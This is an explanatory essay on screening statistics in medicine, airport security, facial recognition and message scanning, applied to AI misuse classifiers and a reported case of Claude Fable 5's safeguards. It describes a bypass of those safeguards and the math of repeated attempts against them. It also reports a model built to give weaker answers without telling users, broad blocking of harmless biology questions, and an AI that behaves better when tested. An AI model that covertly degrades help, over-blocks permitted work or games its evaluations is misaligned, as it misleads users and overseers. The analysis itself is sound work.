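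Japan's screening for neuroblastoma was a public program with a good scientific rationale, unlike Korea's neck scans, which were an untested commercial sideline. Neuroblastoma is a cancer of nerve tissue that mainly affects small children, and its tumors release chemicals that show up in urine. Babies with the disease usually survive, while older children often die of it, so catching it in babies seemed an obvious way to save lives. From the mid-1980s Japan offered every six-month-old a urine test. The test found tumors, and nearly all the babies diagnosed this way survived.

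Two controlled studies of neuroblastoma screening appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002. In Germany, Freimut Schilling and colleagues compared about 1.5 million children screened at around age one with 2.1 million children in states that didn't offer the test. Neuroblastoma killed 1.3 per 100,000 in the screened group and 1.2 in the unscreened group. The rates of advanced disease were also nearly the same, at 3.7 and 3.8 per 100,000. In Quebec, William Woods and colleagues tested babies at three weeks and six months and also found no reduction in deaths. Many neuroblastomas in babies disappear without treatment, and the ones that kill older children are mostly not present at six months. The test was finding harmless tumors, and some babies had surgery and chemotherapy for them.

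Japan ended the program in 2004, after an expert committee reviewed the evidence. The decision still has critics. In 2008 Eiso Hiyama and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* that Japanese children born in the screening years were less likely to die of neuroblastoma than those born before. But treatment had also improved, and a comparison across decades can't separate the effect of screening from that of better treatment as well as the German study could.

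### A blood test with few false alarms

A blood test called Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, comes close to solving the false-alarm problem. It checks for many kinds of cancer at once by looking for DNA fragments with chemical marks typical of tumors. GRAIL funded a trial of it with the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 once a year for up to three years. They tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest.

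*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.45%, and 52% of the alarms were real. This share was possible because the test looks for many cancers together. About 1.5% of the tests were on people who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. If the test had looked only for a cancer that affects one person in 2,000, about one alarm in ten would have been real, even with the same false positive rate and no missed cases.

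The trial mainly tested whether the test would reduce late-stage cancers (stages 3 and 4), when a tumor has usually grown large or spread. Its designers had expected these to fall by about 20% in 12 kinds of cancer that cause most cancer deaths. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found no reduction.

| People with a cancer of the 12 kinds | Tested | Not tested |
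|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 or 2 | 647 | 559 |
| Stage 3 | 360 | 287 |
| Stage 4 | 341 | 394 |
| Stage 3 or 4 (main measure) | 706 | 688 |

(The rows for stages 3 and 4 come from a separate count and don't quite add up to the last row.)

By these figures, late-stage cancers made up 55% of the staged cancers in the untested group and 52% in the tested group. The percentage was lower in the tested group only because the test had added early cancers to the total. Slightly more people in the tested group had late-stage cancer, so a press release could mislead readers by calling the lower percentage a shift toward earlier diagnosis. Sasieni and colleagues had foreseen this problem and required a drop in the rate of late-stage cancer, because overdiagnosis alone might lower the proportion.

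The results can also be read more hopefully. Stage 4 cancers, the deadliest, were 14% less common in the tested group, and the gap widened from 9% in the first year to 26% in the third. The first round of any screening program picks up a backlog of old tumors, some already advanced, so later rounds better show how an established program would perform. Some of the extra stage 3 cancers might otherwise have been found at stage 4. However, the trial's statistical plan treated the stage 4 results as descriptive, and the uncertainty range for the 14% reduction just reaches zero.

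Cancer stage is also only a stand-in for death. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, published before the results, called the use of stage as an end point unprecedented and questioned what a three-year trial could show. The researchers plan to count deaths later, but the trial is probably too small to show clearly whether the test reduces them. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, quotes the "unambiguous 'no'" given in the main paper's accompanying editorial on whether the test was ready for the whole population.

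The Galleri blood test's low false alarm rate comes with many missed cancers. Neal and colleagues found that it caught 31% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a test, from 89% of liver and bile duct cancers to 2.5% of melanomas. Of the people with a clear result, 1.1% were diagnosed with cancer within the year, compared with 1.5% of everyone tested. A clear result therefore offers little reassurance, and a health service would have to tell people so plainly.

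### Misses, and the CervicalCheck dispute

Every screening program misses some cases, and not all of these misses are errors. Among women who get regular mammograms, 28% to 33% of breast cancers are found between screenings, according to Løberg and colleagues. When radiologists reviewed the earlier images, they found that about 35% of these cancers had been visible but overlooked, while the other 65% were not visible on those images.

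The Irish public first learned from a court case that cervical screening had missed some women's abnormal cells. The national program, CervicalCheck, began in 2008 and sent many of its smear tests to laboratories in the United States. A smear is a sample of cells that a trained screener examines under a microscope for early signs of cancer. According to the Irish health service, about 20 women in every 1,000 have abnormal cells, and one round of smear tests misses around five of those 20. The program relied on repeat tests to find those women's abnormal cells later, since cervical cancer usually takes years to develop.

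In April 2018 Vicky Phelan, who was dying of cervical cancer, settled a case against a Texas laboratory for €2.5 million. The laboratory had reported her 2011 smear as clear. CervicalCheck, Ireland's screening program, re-examined the slide in 2014, after her diagnosis, and concluded that the result was wrong, but she only found out in 2017. It soon emerged that the program had revised the results of more than 200 women with cancer and had not told most of them.

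The official inquiry, led by the public health doctor Gabriel Scally, found no reason in its 2018 report to stop using the laboratories. Scally blamed the management of the whole system, especially the failure to tell the women. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in Britain then re-examined the slides of 1,038 women who had developed cancer. In 2019 it reported that its experts disagreed with the original result in 308 cases and saw a missed chance to prevent the cancer or find it earlier in 159. It judged these findings to be in line with the English program and said women could have confidence in CervicalCheck.

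Those numbers are easy to misread because the reviewers looked only at women who got cancer, the group where misses are concentrated. If a program correctly cleared a million women and missed cancer in 200, a review of those 200 would find an error rate of 100%. The reviewers also knew, as the original screeners did not, that every woman had gone on to develop cancer, and a faint abnormality is much easier to see when one knows it is there.

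None of this prevented a loss of trust in the program in 2018. The government offered a free repeat smear to any woman who was worried, and so many accepted that the laboratories fell behind by around 80,000 tests. Women then waited months for results, including some who had abnormal cells.

The courts had to decide which misses were negligent. In 2019 the High Court awarded €2.1 million to Ruth Morrissey, another woman with terminal cancer, and her husband. The judge wrote that a screener should have "absolute confidence" before passing a slide as clear. Doctors protested that no screener can be certain, and that under this standard laboratories would have to recall huge numbers of healthy women or stop work.

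The Supreme Court largely upheld the award in March 2020 but explained "absolute confidence" more narrowly. The test in Irish law was still whether a competent screener, using ordinary care, could have made the same error. The expert witnesses had described "absolute confidence" as the profession's own rule that a screener in doubt about a slide should not pass it as clear. A screener who follows the rule can still miss an abnormality without being negligent. But a laboratory can't defend a careless reading by showing that its overall miss rate is normal, because the court is judging how one slide was read.

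### What carries over to AI

An AI company that reports how many accounts it banned or messages it blocked is like a Korean clinic counting tumors. Many of those flags will be correct but prevent no harm, because a curious teenager who asks how to make a nerve agent was never going to make one. It is better to compare the rate of harm between groups, which a large chatbot can do more easily than medicine because it has so many users. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 a year and a new safeguard prevents a fifth of it, two random groups of 50 million users would show about 500 cases and 400 over a year, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the company usually can't see the harm happen, and there is no equivalent of a cancer registry to record it. The company also couldn't ethically switch off a proven safeguard for half its users, although it could compare two versions. For a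 catastrophe such as a biological attack, there would be no cases to count in either group, so the company would have to use a proxy, such as how far expert testers get. The Galleri trial shows how uncertain the link between a proxy and the real outcome can be.

Researchers followed women for years after a false mammogram alarm, and developers could do the same for users after a wrongful block or ban. They could draw a random sample of flagged accounts and find out how many people lost work, gave up on a legitimate question or stopped using the service. But it is harder to tell which users were wrongly flagged. A biopsy or a few years of waiting usually reveals a false mammogram alarm, while a chemist and a poisoner may have typed the same words. A wrongful refusal also usually does far less harm than an unnecessary operation.

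CervicalCheck's experience is a reason for AI companies to publish their expected miss rate before the first scandal, and to promise in advance whom they will tell when they find a miss. Users and politicians could then compare a particular failure with the published rate. The rate wouldn't excuse a careless failure, just as it didn't excuse a careless reading of a slide. It could also go out of date much faster than in medicine, because a new trick for getting past a classifier can spread in a day, while cervical cells look much the same from year to year. Publishing details could also help people get past the classifier. A health service can safely announce that its test misses most melanomas, because the announcement doesn't make melanomas harder to detect. But if a developer announced which kinds of weapons questions its classifier tends to miss, people who wanted such answers would know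 what to ask.

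## What did security screening learn about opponents who adapt?

Unlike tumors, people who smuggle weapons onto planes can change their methods once they know how the search works. The sensitivity of a security screen is therefore less stable than that of a mammogram.

Security agencies also know less than doctors about how well their screening works. A hospital eventually hears about most of the cancers it missed, because the patients fall ill. Nobody knows how many passengers in a billion mean to attack a plane, so nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of an airport search. If a year passes without an attack, the searches may have stopped or deterred one, or nobody may have planned one.

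### Weapons that testers hid

Agencies can avoid part of this problem by sending in testers who pose as attackers. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that November that equipment, procedures and staff had all failed. His office tested again in 2017, and ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. The department keeps the official results of both rounds classified.

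Seventy attempts is a small sample, but it is enough to put the miss rate in tests like these somewhere between 88% and 99%.

In 2015, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners also found 2,653 guns in carry-on bags at checkpoints. Many of the owners said they had forgotten the gun was there. Screeners can be fairly good at finding forgotten guns and still miss nearly everything a tester hides carefully. A miss rate estimated from forgotten guns would therefore have been far too low for weapons hidden by a terrorist. The miss rate from the tests could be too high, because the testers worked for the same department as the screeners and a real attacker might know less about checkpoints.

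### Reading passengers' behavior

TSA also employed about 3,000 officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined this program several times. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), TSA had spent about $900 million on it since 2007 and had launched it without checking that the method worked. GAO also reviewed the research on detecting deception and, according to The Washington Times (2013), found that the officers did at best slightly better than chance.

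Suppose an officer flags 55% of attackers and 50% of everyone else. A flag then raises the odds that a passenger is an attacker by 10%. If one in 10 million passengers is an attacker, about one in 9 million flagged passengers is.

TSA's own study didn't establish whether the program was effective. GAO pointed out that the officers knew which passengers had been picked for their behavior and which at random, so they may have checked the first group more closely. TSA's plan for measuring performance allowed another three years before the agency could begin to report on the program's effectiveness.

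In 2017 GAO checked the 178 sources that TSA had cited for its revised list of 36 warning signs. Only three of the sources were valid evidence, and they supported eight of the signs, according to findings reprinted in the travel blog post *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS* (wandr.me). TSA cut the program's funding but kept using behavior detection. The trade publication HSToday reported that TSA had 2,541 screeners trained in it at 117 airports in January 2019.

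Behavior detection is harder to test than X-ray screening. A mock bomb looks like a real one on the screen, but a tester posing as a terrorist doesn't have a terrorist's reasons to be afraid. TSA could have sent testers past its officers for years without learning how often the officers would spot a real attacker.

### Three million faces in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers when it finds a match. In the year to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* gives the total number of alerts as 2,077, so about 99.5% of them were correct.

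This agrees with Bayes' rule. About one passer-by in 1,450 set off a correct alert and only about one in 300,000 set off a false one, so correct alerts, though rare, were around 200 times as common as false ones.

The results for 2026 look similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every deployment. From January 6 to September 7, the cameras scanned about 4.1 million faces and raised about 2,400 alerts, 13 of which were confirmed as false. Officers recorded roughly 40 more as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were false, about 98% of the alerts would still be correct.

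The police get so few false alerts partly by accepting more misses. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured the effects of different thresholds. His team at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had volunteers walk past police cameras about 4,000 times. The team then compared the video with a list of the volunteers and 178,000 other people, and scaled the number of false alerts down to what would be expected with a watchlist of 10,000.

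| Threshold | Passes on which the software recognized a listed person | Expected false alerts per million passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 40 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 40 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 140 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 270 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 650 |

At a threshold of 0.56, Black volunteers made 29% of the passes but were 22 of the 33 people the software wrongly matched. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60, the software's default, or higher. The police set a minimum of 0.6 and typically use 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Every deployment in the log through early September used 0.64.

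At a threshold of 0.56, the police might have had about 400 more correct alerts in the year to September 2025, but they would also have had around 2,000 false ones instead of the ten they had at 0.64. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that even at 0.64, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The police replied that ten people are too few to show a bias. That is fair, but Mansfield's results at lower thresholds are a reason to keep tracking false alerts by race.

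The 79% applies to people who aren't trying to avoid the cameras. Mansfield asked his volunteers to walk normally and not look down at their phones, and he left out people who keep their faces hidden. The police announce each deployment in advance and put up signs, so some wanted people presumably stay away and aren't counted as either alerts or misses.

A correct alert also means only that the person is on the watchlist. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objected in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were sex offenders or stalkers under court orders, and officers stopped them to check that they were obeying the conditions.

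The same kind of technology did much worse on the railways. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, and got one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests. False alarms can't explain the difference, as there was only one. Most likely, hardly anyone on the rail police's watchlist walked past the cameras.

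### Scanning private messages

European Union lawmakers have argued since 2022 about a proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, to scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Supporters and critics often quote error rates for different kinds of scanning.

One kind of tool compares images with a database of known abuse material. In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission cited an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching software, makes no more than one false match in 50 billion. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft keeps the software confidential. Other tools try to recognize new images or signs that an adult is grooming a child, which takes much more judgment. For one of Microsoft's grooming detectors, the Commission cited an accuracy of 88%, meaning that reviewers dismissed 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged. This figure is a positive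 predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many abusive conversations the tool missed or what share of innocent ones it flagged.

Scientists who signed an open letter against the proposal in May 2024 calculated how many false alarms it could produce on WhatsApp, whose users send 140 billion messages a day. If detectors examined one in 100 messages and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those, there would be 1.4 million false alarms a day. With PhotoDNA's claimed error rate, the same 1.4 billion checks a day would produce about ten false alarms a year. The scientists assumed their error rate, which is far more plausible for detecting grooming than for detecting copies of known images.

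Police figures suggest a success rate below 88%. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports in 2024 from the American clearing house that collects them from technology companies, and found no crime under German law in nearly half. Some of these were probably detection errors. Others may have been images that are illegal in the United States but not in Germany, so that share isn't the software's false alarm rate.

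The law has moved away from compulsory scanning. In November 2025 the member states approved a negotiating position without the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Companies had been scanning voluntarily under a temporary exemption from privacy rules. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and the EU revived it in July. The owners of services such as Outlook, Gmail and Instagram may again search for abuse images and videos, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026).

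The exemption runs until April 3, 2028, while negotiators work on a permanent law. In late September, they failed to agree about private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By December 1, they had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had not decided whether companies may look for new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve each search of specific targets. The next round of talks is due on December 8. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the proposal, publicized a new letter against indiscriminate scanning that nearly 600 scientists have signed.

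### Must screening for rare threats fail?

Vera Wilde argues in *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?* that better technology can't fix programs like these. Mass screening is "doomed to fail", she writes, when the problem is rare, the signs of it are uncertain and follow-up checks do harm. Her examples include lie detectors, Chat Control and mammography. In her view, they all force a choice between too many false alarms and too many misses, the same choice that the National Academies found unacceptable in polygraph screening.

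Wilde accepts that AI can improve the trade-off. In a simulation using Danish records, an algorithm cut unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions for suspected urinary infections by 15% to 20% while treating just as many real infections. The researchers could check this because a laboratory result arrived about three days after each prescription. Wilde doubts that anyone can check a lie detector this way in real use.

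Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, argues mathematically that systems that combine many weak clues can flag many innocent people. Imagine a system that records 1,000 facts about each resident of a city, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one of them. The chance of matching on 15 facts chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But suppose the system flags anyone who matches on any 15 or more of the 1,000. An innocent person has five matches on average, so the chance of being flagged is 0.0226% by the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. A city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts.

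Raising the threshold helps more than Pollanen's conclusion suggests. If the system required 20 matches, the expected number of false alerts in the city would fall from 226 to about 0.35. Pollanen is right that this protection weakens as data accumulate. With 2,000 facts per person, a threshold of 20 would produce about 3,450 false alerts, though a threshold of 30 would bring the number back below one. However, a real criminal might not have 30 matches either, and Pollanen doesn't analyze how well the system would detect real targets. The calculation also treats the matches as independent, but someone who works on a high-crime street could match on dozens of facts for that reason alone.

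Pollanen calls a system unreliable if it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. By that standard, London's cameras and every cancer screening program are unreliable. But such a system can still narrow a search. Suppose Pollanen's city has ten real criminals and the system with the threshold of 15 flags eight of them. The police would have 234 people to look into instead of a million. As with a positive blood test, the value of that list depends on how easily and harmlessly a second check can clear the innocent people on it.

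London's police have a cheap second check. An officer compares the person with the photograph before deciding whether to stop them, and can then ask who they are. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers didn't stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The polygraph has no such second test, and neither does behavior detection. Wilde's conditions fit those two programs well and fit the cameras badly. (The cameras still scan the faces of three million people who are not on any list, and anyone who objects to that will object however accurate they are.)

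Screening a narrower group also weakens the argument because it raises the base rate, as when police give polygraphs to suspects rather than to a whole staff. But the agency needs good evidence for choosing the group, and an opponent who works out how the agency chose can recruit someone outside the group.

### Attacks that never happen

A screen can be worth having even if it never catches anyone, because people who expect to be caught may not try. Accuracy figures don't measure this benefit. A screen that deterred everyone would have no real cases to find, so every alarm would be false and its positive predictive value would be zero.

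The best evidence comes from a time when attacks were common. Hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 25 American planes in 1972. The United States began searching every passenger in January 1973, and there were fewer than five attempts that year. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that the searches and a higher chance of capture had prevented between 41 and 67 hijackings in four years. Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the searches caused.

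Some attackers seem to have switched to other targets. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. An airline could count the drop in hijackings as a success, but a government responsible for all its citizens would have to subtract the new attacks from that benefit.

For rarer attacks there is no such record to compare with. Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* describes GAO's 2017 recommendation that TSA look for ways to assess how much its programs deter attacks. Until an agency can do that, it can defend any program that catches nobody by claiming that the program deters attackers. The claim may be true, but the agency could make it just as easily about a program that had no effect.

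### When an opponent can try again

Someone who wants dangerous help from a chatbot can usually try again after a refusal. Let m be the share of such attempts that the safeguards miss, and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a success grows in the same way as one user's chance of a false alarm:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − m)^k

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
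|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A classifier that catches 90% of attempts stops fewer than 90% of the people who try repeatedly. If 100 people try ten times each, about 65 of them get through at least once.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Somebody who sends the same request ten times will probably get the same result each time, so the formula overstates the risk from a lazy opponent. It understates the risk from a skilled one, who learns from each refusal and is more likely to succeed on later attempts.

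The miss rate may also be wrong, because most of the misuse in ordinary traffic probably comes from people who make little effort to hide what they want. Their requests are easy to catch, like forgotten guns at an airport. Developers can get a more realistic figure by paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards, as the Department of Homeland Security did at its checkpoints. That figure holds only until somebody finds a method the testers didn't think of.

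Airports have an advantage here, since a smuggler whom they catch with a bomb goes to prison and doesn't come back the next day. An AI company can only shut out an account. Let b be the chance that a blocked attempt gets the person shut out for good, and suppose that they otherwise keep trying until they succeed:

chance of ever succeeding = m / (m + (1 − m) × b)

If the classifier misses 10% of attempts, the person succeeds 10% of the time when the company ends their access after the first blocked attempt. If each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of ending their access, they succeed 53% of the time, and if the chance is 1%, they succeed 92% of the time. Making it harder to come back can therefore matter as much as making the classifier more accurate. But banning people after a single flag would mostly ban innocent customers, and waiting for several flags would still ban those whose ordinary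 work keeps triggering the classifier.

Repetition helps a screen when the target has to get past it every time. London's cameras miss a listed person on 21% of passes, but someone who walks past twice has a 96% chance of being recognized at least once, if the passes are independent. Similarly, a person who needs many separate answers to build a weapon has to get past an AI's screen for each one. If the screen misses 10% of these requests and the person gets only one try at each, the chance of getting three answers is one in 1,000. This protection disappears if the person finds one method that works for every question.

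Accidental failures don't adapt in this way. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine isn't trying to get the mistake past a classifier, and it doesn't learn from being caught unless the developer retrains it. Medical screening is the closer model for failures like this. A miss rate measured on a fair sample of real conversations should stay roughly right until the model, the classifier or the users change. An AI system that could tell when it was being tested, and behaved better then, would be an exception. Its developer would have to be suspicious of good test results, just as airport security can't assume that a calm passenger is harmless.

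## Where should the threshold be set, and who bears the errors?

London's police chose a threshold of 0.64 for their cameras, and an AI company has to make the same kind of choice for every classifier that scores messages. Accuracy tests can't determine the best threshold, because it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### The ROC curve

A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots a test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. At the strictest threshold the test flags nobody, so both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold raises both rates until the test flags everyone and both reach 100%. A worthless test flags cases and harmless people at the same rate at every threshold, so its curve is a straight diagonal line. A good test's curve climbs steeply at first, because real cases are far more likely than harmless people to get the highest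 scores.

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless person. The National Research Council used this area as its accuracy index for polygraphs. Its two thresholds for the imaginary 10,000 employees were two points on the same curve. The looser threshold had 80% sensitivity and a 16% false positive rate, while the stricter one had 20% sensitivity and a 0.4% false positive rate.

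The area under the ROC curve is a poor guide to how well a classifier will work when it screens a billion messages a day. At that volume, the only usable thresholds are those that wrongly flag a small fraction of 1% of harmless messages. These lie at the far left of the curve, while the area mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would choose.

It is more useful to compare the errors that a change of threshold adds and removes. Loosening the polygraph threshold from strict to loose catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. An employer should make that change only if missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting a loyal employee. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the same change would fail only about one more innocent person for every four additional guilty people caught.

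### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The same reasoning works for a single message. Write M for the cost of missing a real case, A for the cost of a false alarm, and q for the chance that this message is a real case, given everything the classifier has picked up. Leaving the message alone costs q × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q) × A. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

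q / (1 − q) > A / M

The left side is the odds that the message is a real case. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the odds before anyone looked, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier this evidence is in a real case than in a harmless one. Substituting that and rearranging gives the rule for the threshold:

flag when likelihood ratio > (A / M) × ((1 − p) / p)

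Suppose that one message in a million is a real case and that a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Then A / M is 1/10,000 and (1 − p) / p is 999,999, so the evidence must favor "case" by about 100 to 1.

| A miss costs this many times as much as a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed, base rate 1 in a million | Likelihood ratio needed, base rate 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a borderline flag is real |
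|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

The last column depends only on the costs. If a miss really is 10,000 times as bad, a developer should flag a message that is almost certainly harmless. A likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, so in the bottom row the developer would have to flag everything that looks even slightly worse than average. (On a ROC curve, the likelihood ratio at a given score is the slope of the curve at that point, so the rule picks out the place where the curve has flattened to the required slope.)

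Doctors have used a version of this rule for half a century. In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer argued that a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

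*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980) added the option of a further test, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test in between. AI companies that send uncertain flags to a human reviewer use the middle range in the same way.

Pauker and Kassirer measured the harm of a missed diagnosis by the benefit treatment would have provided. Missing a case of an untreatable disease therefore does the patient very little harm. Similarly, when an AI company fails to block a request, the failure does only as much harm as blocking the request would have prevented.

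Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the rule into a score for whole tests in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). Their *net benefit* counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, scaled down by how much less each one matters:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × A / M) / number screened

The weapons classifier from the earlier example raises 0.9 real alarms and 500 false ones per million exchanges. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the 500 false alarms cancel out 0.05 of a real one, and the net benefit is 0.85 per million. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, they cancel out 5, and the net benefit is −4.1, so the developer would do better to switch the classifier off. Net benefit is zero at a ratio of about 560. Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit for a range of ratios, since patients disagree about how much unnecessary treatment they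 would accept to avoid a missed cancer. A developer could publish the same kind of graph.

For AI misuse, two of the numbers in the rule are very uncertain: how common real attempts are, and the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If real attempts are a hundred times rarer than the developer thinks, it should require evidence a hundred times stronger before flagging anything. To convert a classifier's score into a likelihood ratio, the developer needs many real cases with high scores, and for biological weapons it has mainly its own testers' imitations. Even if the developer refuses to estimate how bad each kind of error is, any threshold it sets implies a ratio between them. A company that blocks a message with a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous is acting as if a miss were at least 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary block.

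### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic had to make this choice for its model Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a query, a weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Even people asking about their lab results got the weaker model.

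Anthropic defended this by comparing it with holding the model back for weeks or months until it had a better classifier. That argument is strong on launch day, because a biologist whose questions went to the older model was no worse off than if Fable 5 had stayed unreleased, and everyone outside biology gained. It is weaker after a few months, when a user can fairly compare the broad classifier with the narrower one that Anthropic might have built by then.

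Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach in cybersecurity. The classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous or could go either way, and they also deliberately block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One reason, which follows from the cost rule, is that a few dangerous requests look nearly harmless. The other reason, which has no equivalent in medicine, is that a trick that only slightly fools the classifier will get answers to requests in the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Getting answers to more dangerous requests takes a much better trick. The margin is therefore worth blocking partly as a buffer, whatever the chance that any one request in it is an attack.

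Three days after the launch, that margin became a political issue. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

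Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocking Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit what attackers could do, because in Anthropic's own tests several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

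If M were only the harm that a hacker could do with the answer, the extra false alarms would not have been worth it. But another reported bypass could have meant Anthropic losing its newest model for another three weeks. Programmers bore the extra false alarms, and much of the benefit was the model's return. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each bypass by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. That would amount to an agreed estimate of how bad a miss is, and might make governments less likely to treat a minor bypass as a major one.

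Users complained from the first day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Most of the anger was about a separate restriction on advanced AI development. Fable 5 was designed to give weaker help when it detected such work, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, objected that people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help too.

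Anthropic apologized within a day and made that restriction visible. False alarms do much less harm when users can see them. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another company's model, but someone who gets an answer that was weakened without notice may rely on it. Users also can't complain about false alarms they don't notice, so the developer has less evidence for correcting its classifier.

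### Moving a threshold and improving a classifier

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A developer can get a result like that by raising the threshold, which moves the classifier to another point on the same ROC curve and lets more dangerous requests through. Or it can build a classifier that separates the two kinds of request better, which gives it a new and higher curve. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmless biology questions and 100 dangerous ones:

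| Version (made-up figures) | Harmless questions blocked | Dangerous questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 of 1,000 | 99 of 100 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 135 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 |
| Better classifier | 135 of 1,000 | 99 of 100 |

In ordinary traffic, nearly every blocked question is harmless, so a company could announce "85% fewer fallbacks" for either of the last two rows. A reader would need the miss rate to know which row the announcement described.

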